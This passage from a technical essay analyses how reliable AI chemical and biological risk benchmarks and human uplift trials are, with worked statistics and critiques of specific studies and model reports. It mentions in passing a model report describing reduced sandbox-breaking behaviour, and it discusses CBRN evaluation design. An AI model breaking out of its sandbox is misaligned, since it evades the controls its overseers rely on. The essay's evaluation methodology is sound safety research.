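| 40 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Adding old, weak models to the comparison would also raise the reliability coefficient, but the test would be no better at telling frontier models apart. A report that gives the coefficient therefore needs to include the list of models tested and the spread of their scores.

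### Saturated tests

A saturated test restricts the range too. Suppose the average score on the 40 questions rises to 95% and the standard deviation of true scores falls to 2 points. Random error also shrinks, from 7.9 points to 3.4, because there is less uncertainty about whether a model will answer correctly. But the true differences shrink even more, so reliability drops to 0.25.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation in much the same way: a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the leading models. Across the 60 language-model benchmarks it analyzes, keeping the test set private had little effect on saturation. Secrecy may prevent models from learning the answers during training, but they can still become capable enough to answer nearly every question.

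The number of questions on a test can also overstate how many help distinguish between systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the ten best systems on a programming benchmark with 500 tasks. All ten solved 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so only 164 could separate them. If only a third of new questions separated systems, an evaluator who needed 400 that did might have to write about 1,200.

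The 336 uninformative tasks separated systems very well across the full range from 2023 to 2025, on average better than the 164 informative ones, so they were not badly written. An evaluator who chose tasks for how well they had separated older models could therefore produce a test that cannot tell new models apart.

Item response theory makes it possible to study this question by question. It estimates each model's ability, θ, together with each question's difficulty, b, and discrimination, a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

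P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's probability of answering correctly. For a given discrimination, the information is highest when P is 50%. A question that the model answers correctly 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published by RAND in August 2026, applies this theory to tests of biological knowledge that could serve both legitimate research and weapons work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what can be learned from benchmark data about AI's new capabilities. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but some still separate current models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

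Gains on difficult tasks are easier to see when those tasks are scored separately. If a benchmark contains 80 tasks that every model solves and 20 that separate the models, a 10-point gain on the 20 difficult tasks raises the overall score by only 2 points. Dropping the easy tasks would also make the test cheaper to run, but it would not raise reliability, because a task that every model always solves adds the same amount to each score and affects neither the ranking nor the random error. Raising reliability would take more tasks at the right difficulty, or better ones. The link between the difficult tasks and real risk is also theoretical, and item response theory cannot confirm it without data on real outcomes.

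The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 1,273 questions, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the vast majority of them provided little information about a model of median ability, while a small number provided most of it. The informative questions might be different for a frontier model, whose ability is well above the median.

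Evaluators can use such results to shorten a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict models' performance. One method is to choose each question based on the model's previous answers, so that the model mostly sees questions near its level. For a secret test, this would also expose fewer questions in each evaluation. But the method needs good estimates of every question's difficulty and discrimination, and few weapons evaluators have answers from 192 models. The paper warns that it is harder to get enough variation in the answers from a small sample of models.

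### Estimates from a handful of models

Reliability describes differences between models, so the number of models limits how precisely anyone can estimate it. Suppose an evaluator obtains an estimate of 0.80. Standard formulas, which treat the models as a random sample from a larger population with normally distributed scores, give these 95% intervals for the true reliability:

| Models | Interval from two parallel forms | Interval from KR-20 with 40 questions |
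|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

A reliability cannot be negative, so the lowest figure means only that two forms and five models provide almost no information. KR-20 gives narrower intervals because it uses the answers to all 40 questions, but with five models the implied ceiling could still be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.99. If the five were frontier models and KR-20 was 0.29, the interval would run from below zero to 0.91, which is too wide to support or refute most claims about the test.

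Real intervals are probably wider. Successive models from one company share training data and methods, so five of them may provide less information than five independent models. Evaluators also usually choose models for their importance or availability, not at random.

Adding questions reduces the error in each score but not the uncertainty about how much models differ. If five observed scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation in the wider population of models could be anywhere from about 3 to 14. Random error is easier to estimate because every question and every repeated run provides evidence about it. An evaluator with few models can therefore report the error variance and show what the reliability would be for several plausible spreads among models, as in the table for the 40-question test. This is more informative than a single coefficient that depends on which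 five models were available.

### What outsiders can calculate

Outsiders cannot calculate KR-20 or split-half estimates from a published score, because both require the result for each question. But if a company publishes the number of questions and the scores of several models, they can use a related formula, KR-21:

KR-21 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − m(1 − m) / (K × s²))

Here m is the average score as a proportion and s² is the variance of the scores. Suppose five models score 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% on a secret test with 40 questions. This looks like a clear ranking, with 20 points between the best and the worst. The average is 0.55 and the variance is 0.00625, so KR-21 is:

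40/39 × (1 − 0.2475 / (40 × 0.00625)) = 0.01

These scores vary about as much as we would expect from random error alone, so they provide no evidence for the ranking. The estimate doesn't prove that the models are equally capable, because with only five models it is very imprecise. KR-21 also assumes that all questions are equally hard. If they differ in difficulty, KR-21 is lower than KR-20, which makes it a cautious estimate for outsiders.

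Outsiders who have only one model's score can estimate its random error from the number of questions, but to estimate the test's reliability they would also need to know how much models differ. If the company also publishes results from repeated runs, outsiders can estimate how much of the error comes from chance differences between runs. Scores for the same models on another test provide a further check, because the two sets of scores can correlate strongly only if both tests are reasonably reliable or share errors.

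Published totals also do not show whether several questions depend on the same fact, whether a few questions account for most of the differences in scores, or whether the grader favours one model. Outsiders cannot try the questions with another scaffold either.

Testing the public version of a model with different questions cannot always replace the secret test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and a different model, Opus 5, responds instead. An outsider who tested Fable could therefore get a score that partly measured Opus 5. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser safeguards.

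Outside evaluators with early access can do more, but they may not be testing the final model. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio ran four question-and-answer benchmarks on the later of two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). Comparing checkpoints would mix random error with real changes in ability, so it could not replace repeated runs of one checkpoint.

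A company could publish a grid of results without revealing any questions. The grid would have a row for each model, a column for each unnamed question and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Outsiders could then calculate KR-20, compare different halves of the test and count the questions that still separate frontier models. If the grid seemed too sensitive to publish, an independent organisation could do the calculations and publish the results.

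### What companies disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Several of its 28 criteria give outsiders the information they need to assess random error. A company should state how many questions the model answered, how many times the company ran the test and how uncertain the result is. If people graded the answers, the company should report how well they agreed. If a model graded them, the company should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other automated graders.

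When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows companies to share them with an independent party that confirms this in the model report. The number of questions and runs should rarely need to be kept secret, since neither reveals the content of the questions.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers the reliability of the total score or the spread between models, which is needed to calculate it. McCaslin and colleagues also note that STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company can comply fully while using a poor test.

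When each question has several parts, a test's reliability also depends on how results on those parts are related. The standard's example of good reporting describes 48 questions with an average of six laboratory steps to check in each. If all 288 steps were independent, the test's reliability for frontier models with a spread of 5 points would be about 0.74. If a model always got the steps in a question either all right or all wrong, the reliability would be only 0.33. The real figure would probably be somewhere between the two, but outsiders could not calculate it without knowing how closely results on steps within a question are related.

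In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each report's best-documented evaluation, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google labelled its confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic provided.

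The Claude report also included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. If models averaged 50% on it, the same calculation as before would give a reliability of about 0.77 for models with a spread of 15 points and 0.25 for a spread of 5. Outsiders could not tell which figure was closer without scores from other models.

The o3 report shows how the answer format can hide a difference between models. On a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later required models to select every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have become saturated. A published confidence interval would have shown the random error around each 59% score, but not that the format had reduced the difference between the models.

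These findings describe three unusually detailed reports from one season. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

In their June 2025 review of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found a more basic obstacle to estimating reliability: they rarely knew how one company's model would perform on another company's private test. Anthropic reported ten biological-risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had run any. Outside organisations had compared more models, with the UK AI Security Institute testing five in May 2024 and RAND's studies covering more than 30. But some of these comparisons did not name the models,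 so nobody could match their scores with results from other tests.

Companies have since disclosed some details about repeated answers. OpenAI, for instance, based its scores for GPT-Rosalind-6 on 32 answers per question. Those answers are enough to estimate how much the model varies by chance, but the final percentage does not show that variation.

Anthropic now recommends much of what outsiders would need to estimate a test's reliability. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company advises developers to check automated graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their tests well enough for others to reproduce the results. It also warns that scores can change with the order of the answer choices.

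Much of Anthropic's evidence on advanced biological and chemical threats no longer comes from question sets. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. These assess whether a model could replace the rare expertise required for a novel chemical or biological weapon. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May 2026.

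The system card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, describes one such exercise, in which experts used the model on two research scenarios with 16 participants each. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the main results. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The quoted passages do not report how closely the graders agreed, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the 6.6-day increase is larger than the usual disagreement between graders.

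## Unreliable expert ratings and outcomes in human uplift trials

An uplift trial compares the average outcomes of people with and without an AI system, so random error affects its result differently from a correlation. Errors in rating individual plans tend to cancel in an average, but they make a real difference between the groups harder to tell from chance. If the outcome is yes or no, recording errors also shrink the measured difference.

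### Rating error and statistical power

Suppose experts rate each participant's plan from 0 to 10. If the rating errors average zero in both groups, the expected difference between the groups' average ratings equals the difference between their average true scores, however noisy the ratings are.

Researchers often report a standardised effect, written d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Error increases that standard deviation. If ρ is the reliability of ratings within each group, then:

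d_observed = d_true × √ρ

For example, if a model improves plans by 1 point on average and the true scores have a standard deviation of 2, the true standardized effect is 0.5. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed standard deviation rises to 2.83 and the standardized effect falls to 0.35, although the average improvement is still 1 point.

A smaller standardised effect takes more people to detect. Power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant difference when a real one exists. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about:

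n = 15.7 / d²

Researchers would need 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5 and 126 to detect an effect of 0.35, so halving the reliability from 1 to 0.5 doubles the size of the trial. If they kept to 63 per group, they would miss the smaller effect about half the time (power of about 51%).

All this assumes that rating errors average zero in both groups. Graders who don't know which participants used a model may still reward the fluent style of its answers. That would bias the measured difference between the groups, and a larger trial would not remove the bias.

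### Detecting an effect with unreliable scores

Low reliability does not by itself prevent a trial from detecting an effect. Reliability also depends on how much participants differ, and a trial can work very well when they hardly differ at all. In this example, a model again improves ratings by 1 point, and the rating error is the same for both sets of participants:

| Participants | True standard deviation | Error standard deviation | Reliability | Standardised effect | People needed per group |
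|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 20 |
| Varied | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 79 |

When participants are similar, their ratings are much less reliable, but the trial needs only a quarter as many people. This is because any variation within the groups, whether from error or real differences in skill, makes the difference between them harder to detect. Similarly, psychologists easily detect the average delay caused by the Stroop task, although the task ranks individuals poorly.

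Unreliable ratings do limit conclusions about individuals, such as whether people who use a model more succeed more often. Those conclusions rest on correlations, so the attenuation formula applies to them.

### Misrecorded successes and failures

Some trials record only whether each participant succeeded. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the researchers record as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that they record as failures. If a share p of a group really succeeded, the expected recorded share is:

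p_recorded = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Subtracting one group's recorded share from the other's gives:

recorded difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If expert ratings have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured difference in success rates is 0.85 times the true difference. For example, if 40% of the people with a model and 20% of those without one succeeded, the trial would record 39% and 22%, a difference of 17 points instead of 20.

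These errors do not cancel because a real success can only be misrecorded as a failure, and the group with more real successes has more of them to misrecord. The recorded difference between the groups is therefore too small. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too small. Researchers who know both error rates can correct it by dividing the recorded difference by the multiplier.

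When success is rare, false successes greatly distort the ratio between the groups' success rates. If the true rates are 10% and 5%, the same error rates produce recorded rates of 13.5% and 9.25%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.46. Missed successes alone would leave the ratio at 2, since they reduce both rates by the same proportion.

Rodriguez and colleagues' recoding of the Active Site notebooks suggests that recording errors can be large. At one preparatory step, it cut the number of passes in the model group from 56 of 60 to 29. If the new coding is right and all 29 had also passed originally, the original coding wrongly passed 27 of the other 31, so its sensitivity was perfect but its specificity was only 13%. With the same error rates in the internet group, a real difference of 20 percentage points between the groups at that step would appear as less than 3. The internet group's error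 rates may have differed, however, and the step was not the trial's main outcome.

### The Amazon and Nemesys study

One of the largest uplift studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), relies on expert ratings. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to write attack plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The paper reports 527 participants, although the group sizes it lists add up to 531.

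The study had three groups. A control group planned with ordinary internet access on the first day only. A crossover group began the same way, then revised its plans with a pre-release model on the second day. A treatment group used the model from the start. To measure how much the model helped with new plans, Gupta and colleagues compared the treatment group with everyone who had planned without it. To measure how much it helped with revision, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the four extra hours of work.

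Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether the participant had used the model. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, another expert also rated the plan. Each plan therefore received four to six ratings, but a technical score such as accuracy came from only two or three people.

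The model counted as providing "material uplift" in a domain if at least one type of rating improved by a statistically significant amount, after correction for multiple comparisons, and by at least 10% of the rating's range, which is 1 point on the 11-point scale. New and revised plans both had to meet these criteria. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain. They describe it mainly in terms of technical ratings of new plans, so it is unclear how the revised plans met the criteria.

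Neither the main text nor the appendices give a coefficient of agreement between the experts. Without one, readers cannot calculate the reliability of the ratings, but they can work out what different values would imply. Averaging raters reduces independent errors, and the Spearman–Brown formula applies to raters as it does to questions. If one expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.4, a true effect of 0.5 would look like this:

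| Experts per plan | Reliability of the average | Observed effect | Participants per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 157 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 95 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 87 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 79 |

Adding a second expert reduces the required sample by 47 participants per group, while going from four experts to six reduces it by only 8. The second expert cuts the total number of plans from 314 to 220 but raises the number of ratings from 314 to 440, so adding one is worthwhile only if participants are expensive compared with ratings.

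The frequency of adjudication offers another way to estimate the noise. If each expert's error had a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly a third of pairs would differ by 3 points or more, compared with about one in twenty if it were 1 point. Amazon could publish how often it needed a third expert without revealing anything about the plans. Any agreement coefficient should use the original pairs of ratings, because adjudication happens only when experts disagree.

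Noisy ratings don't change the measured improvement on average, but they make statistical significance harder to reach, so the study's rule is less likely to find uplift. In the chemical domain, 45 people used the model from the start and 92 planned without it. Suppose the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average ratings had a reliability of 0.6, and the correction covered 20 comparisons. A real improvement of 1 point, the size Amazon considers material, would then be significant in any one comparison only about 19% of the time. The study's failure to find material uplift in three domains is therefore limited evidence that the model provided none.

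The requirement of a 10-percentage-point increase also works poorly for rare outcomes. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. If the average without the model had been 0.3%, the model would have raised it almost ninefold, but by only 2.3 percentage points.

In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further and strengthened content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing. Some of the drop in scores may be regression to the mean. When researchers retest a domain because its noisy score was high, the next score tends to be lower even if nothing has changed. Knowing how reliable the ratings are would help researchers estimate how large a drop to expect from chance alone.

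### Agreement and accuracy

Even perfect agreement among the experts would not show that their ratings were right, because nobody carried out the plans. Gupta and colleagues told the experts to rate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and to accept brief notes if the participant could probably have supplied more detail with more time. If those assumptions were too generous, all the experts could overrate the same plan.

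Technical and operational experts gave very different average estimates for some of the plans made with the model:

| Domain | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts | Chance of mass casualties, technical experts | Chance of mass casualties, operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 11% | 19% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 2.6% | 19.6% |
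| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 21% | 21% |

Each figure is an average over roughly 80 to 90 plans, so most of the random error has cancelled. In the biological domain, the two panels differ more than sevenfold on mass casualties, so at least one of them is badly wrong on average. This affects the study's conclusions because a separate test compares the lower estimate with a threshold based on past attacks. The technical experts' 2.6% is below the biological threshold of 4%, while the operational experts' 19.6% is well above it.

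The historical data also provide a rough check on accuracy. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used, 11 of 214 chemical releases (about 5%) caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts gave delivery and mass casualties the same average chance, 11%, which implies that nearly every delivered attack would cause mass casualties. The fictional scenario involved a large public event, so a figure higher than 5% is plausible, but adding raters could not establish how much higher.

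### The wet-lab trial

Laboratory trials measure whether people can do the work, rather than relying on predictions about their plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that modelled a virology workflow with harmless materials. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome.

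Staff measured samples with instruments and compared the results with fixed pass marks, without knowing which group a sample came from. This avoids most disagreement between experts, but a sample close to the pass mark can still pass or fail by chance. Participants could try as often as they liked, which gives unskilled people more chances of a lucky pass. On the preliminary pipetting task, the median number of attempts needed was eight in the internet group and five in the model group. If an unskilled attempt had a 2% chance of passing, eight attempts would give a 15% chance of at least one pass, and five attempts would give 10%. Specificity would then be lower in the internet group, which would hide some of the model's benefit.

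Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had too little statistical power. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result still rules out the 21.6-percentage-point increase in success rate that the trial was designed to detect, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. The ratio of success rates is less certain because so few people succeeded. Its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

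After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. These estimates suggest a modest benefit but don't establish one, and they depend on how well the five tasks represent other work of this kind.

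Partial progress favoured the model group more consistently. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the comparison group. Counting steps uses more information than a final pass or fail, so it can reveal effects that the main outcome misses. But the recoded notebooks show that people can reach a step without doing it properly, so these gains may overstate how much closer participants came to success.

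Subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the trial's participants with access to models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates and expected a large benefit that did not appear. Experts who rate unexecuted plans could make similar mistakes, though forecasting a group's success rate is a different task from judging a written plan.

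Participants who used language models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, the task with enough successes to analyse. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. However, the interval includes a strong link, and unreliable measurements would weaken this comparison between individuals.

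### What a null result can rule out

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers running uplift trials should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than about raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter. In the earlier example with a true effect of 0.5, 95% power requires 104 people per group if the ratings are perfectly reliable and 208 if their reliability is 0.5.

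They also want researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. The conclusion depends on what counts as large enough. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example. The Active Site trial's interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold improvement but not a doubling.

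Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, so that researchers can compare different tasks. However, a ratio is more sensitive to bias than a difference is. If a grader is 2 points too generous to everyone, true averages of 4 with AI and 2 without become 6 and 4. The difference stays at 2 points, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

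Ratios are also unstable when the group without AI is small or rarely succeeds. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic found a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 with 8 to 10 people per condition. People with only the internet averaged 25% in that trial. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and each group had nine people, the 95% interval would run from about 1.7 to 3.9, mostly because the 25% is uncertain. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. In a group of ten people with a true success rate of 5%, that would happen by chance 60% of the time, yet Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny.

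### Novices on computer tasks

A second 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a large effect on biology tasks done at a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

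Most of the question sets had fixed answers, so disagreement between graders was a minor problem. One right-or-wrong answer is a very noisy measure of a person's ability, but ten of the participants gave about 400 answers in total, alternating between working with and without language models. Averaging over that many answers makes a large effect easy to detect. It is less clear how well the result generalises to other novices, because ten people are a small sample however many questions they answer.

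The improvement also does not show that participants had learned to solve the problems, because some may mainly have passed on a model's answers. Language models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using models. An attacker could also pass on a model's answers, but only for parts of the work that require just a written answer.

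On one long virology task, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about uplift because only 15 people did the task, so even a true effect of 1.5 standard deviations would have been significant only about 80% of the time. All of them received the most important scientific paper, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model. Zhang and colleagues accidentally left part of the task out of the participants' instructions and had to drop 3 of the 10 grading criteria for one section. The mistake complicates comparisons with models working alone, but it affected both groups of novices equally.

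This study and the Active Site trial both used models from around mid-2025, but recording errors probably do not explain why only this study found a large effect. If the odds ratio of 4.16 applied to the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory trial's internet group, about 23% of the model group would have succeeded, which is far outside the observed interval. False successes could hide such an effect. If 5% of real failures were recorded as successes, the internet group's true rate would be about 1.7%. The same odds ratio would raise it to 6.6%, and the trial would record about 11%, which is within the interval. But a participant would have to be recorded as passing all three core tasks to count as a false success, so a 5% rate seems unlikely. A better explanation is that laboratory work requires skills that the computer tasks did not test.

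### Comparing uplift between models

The reliability ceiling also applies when researchers use trials to validate cheaper tests, as SecureBio proposes with its "correlates of uplift". Each model then has one outcome, its measured uplift, whose reliability depends on how much true uplift varies between models.

Suppose researchers run a separate trial for each model with 75 people per group and success rates of around 20%. Random variation between participants gives each estimate of uplift a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If true uplift has a standard deviation of 5 points between models, the reliability is:

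ρ = 5² / (5² + 6.5²) = 0.37

Even a benchmark that tracked true uplift perfectly would correlate at only 0.61 with the trial results. Each trial would need about 510 people per group to reach a reliability of 0.8. If all the models were tested at the same time against one shared internet group, about 255 per group would be enough, because errors in the shared group's success rate would affect every model equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

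## When the ceiling fails or does not answer the question

In the last example, the benchmark's errors were unrelated to those of the laboratory trials. If the errors are related, for instance because both measures share a grader, the correlation can exceed the reliability ceiling. Even when the ceiling holds, it cannot reveal an error that repeats every time, and it does not apply to a claim about a single model.

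### Related errors

The derivation of the attenuation formula assumed that the error in the score, E, was unrelated to the error in the outcome record, F. Without this assumption, Cov(E,F) stays in the numerator. Error makes up a share 1 − ρ_X of the variance in scores and 1 − ρ_Y of the variance in recorded outcomes, so the formula becomes:

r(X,Y) = r(T,U) × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y) + r(E,F) × √((1 − ρ_X) × (1 − ρ_Y))

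Suppose both reliabilities are 0.5, the true scores correlate at 0.8 and the errors also correlate at 0.8. The true scores and the errors then each contribute 0.4 to the observed correlation, which is 0.8 and so above the ceiling of 0.71. If the true scores were uncorrelated, the observed correlation would still be 0.4, so two tests that measured different things would seem to support each other. Raykov, Marcoulides and Patelis (2014) point out in *The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory* that the Spearman–Brown formula and the correction for attenuation also fail when errors are correlated. Errors that tend to have opposite signs lower the observed correlation further than ordinary attenuation would.

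Two biology benchmarks could easily have related errors. They might use the same grader or share some questions, or the questions from both might have leaked into one developer's training data. Agreement between the benchmarks would then partly reflect their shared errors, which makes it weaker evidence that both are sound.

Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, show how far a correlation in real data can exceed the usual limit. They took 13 states' average scores for 2011 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and used each state's average over several years as its true score. The reliabilities were 0.71 for reading and 0.65 for writing, which should have limited the correlation between the two to 0.68. The observed correlation was 0.90, and Spearman's correction raised it to 1.33, although a correlation cannot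 exceed 1.

Related errors added only 0.04 to that correlation. Errors in each subject that were related to true scores in the other added another 0.24. The attenuation formula assumes that neither relationship exists. In writing, 10 of the 13 states scored below their own long-run average that year, so some of the calculated error may have been a real decline.

Errors that are unrelated in a large population can also correlate by chance in a small sample. According to simulations that Nimon and colleagues cite, the correlation between such errors has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of people or systems. With five AI models, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so an evaluator who found a correlation above the ceiling could not conclude from this alone that the tests shared a biased grader or leaked questions.

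Evaluators can create related errors themselves when they estimate reliability. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* describes a simulation that fitted one statistical model to two test sessions together. Each person's estimate for one session drew on data from the other, which raised the correlation between sessions above its true value. Evaluators who estimate AI systems' abilities from two runs should therefore analyse each run separately before correlating the estimates.

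*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* explains that true scores can always be defined so that the remaining errors are unrelated. Defining them this way restores the ceiling. In the example with reliabilities of 0.5, shared error accounts for 0.4 of each test's variance. Moving it into the true scores raises both reliabilities to 0.9 and the ceiling to 0.95, so the observed correlation of 0.8 no longer exceeds the ceiling. But the true scores now include whatever bias the two tests share, and the higher reliabilities do not mean the tests are better.

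### Whether a real attack could share a test's errors

If Y is what actually happened in a real attack, no grader is involved, so there is no F, ρ_Y is 1 and the extra term in the formula disappears. The term would return if Y were someone's record of what happened. For example, investigators who knew that a model had scored high on a weapons test might be more likely to blame the model for an attack, so a score that was high by luck would also distort the record.

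The score's error could also be related to the outcome. Defining the outcome for fixed access and safeguards, as before, prevents a company's reaction to the score from causing this, but an attack might still involve the same tasks as the test. Suppose a model is unusually good at one kind of troubleshooting, and the test contains many questions about it. The resulting increase in its score is error for a claim about biology in general, but the same skill would help an attacker who needed that kind of troubleshooting. Similarly, if the model worked unusually well with the evaluator's scaffold, an attacker who used that scaffold would benefit too.

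By contrast, chance differences between runs of a test in March are unrelated to the answers the model gives an attacker in June. In the earlier example with 40 questions, the ceiling was 0.96 when only these differences counted as error, and 0.80 when the choice of questions and scaffold also counted.

Only the 0.96 ceiling holds for every possible attack. An evaluator could use the 0.80 ceiling to refute a claim that the scores correlate at 0.85 with the weapons outcome, but would first have to argue that attackers' tasks and scaffolds do not especially resemble those in the test. That argument seems reasonable for a general question set. It is harder to defend for a test that experts designed to imitate a particular attack, and such a test may well predict that attack better than its reliability across all biology tasks would allow.

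### Systematic error

Systematic error repeats in the same direction, so it counts as part of the true score and leaves reliability high. *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation* quotes an example from the methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, who imagine a yardstick that is 40 inches long instead of 36. Someone 80 inches tall would measure two yards, or 72 inches, every time. The measurements would still rank people correctly and correlate perfectly with their real heights. But anyone using the yardstick to decide who could walk through a 75-inch doorway would make mistakes, and repeating the measurement would not reveal the error.

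Guessing has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure* (De Chiusole, Granziol and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who knows no algebra and guesses on ten questions with four options each. In classical test theory, this student's true score is 2.5, although most people would say it should be zero. Likewise, a model that knew the answers to 20% of a benchmark's four-option questions and guessed the rest would have a true score of 40%. If every model guesses when it does not know the answer, this bias does not change their ranking, but it matters when a company compares a score with a fixed threshold.

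Systematic error that differs between models is worse, because it also lowers the correlation with the capability that the test should measure. Contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers during training, is a likely cause. Suppose that the capability has a variance of 100 across models and random error has a variance of 50. The reliability is 100/150, or 0.67, and the scores correlate with the capability at 0.82. Now suppose that leaked questions raise each model's score by an amount that depends on its training data and has nothing to do with capability. If these increases have a variance of 100, the results change as follows:

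| | Without leaked questions | With leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
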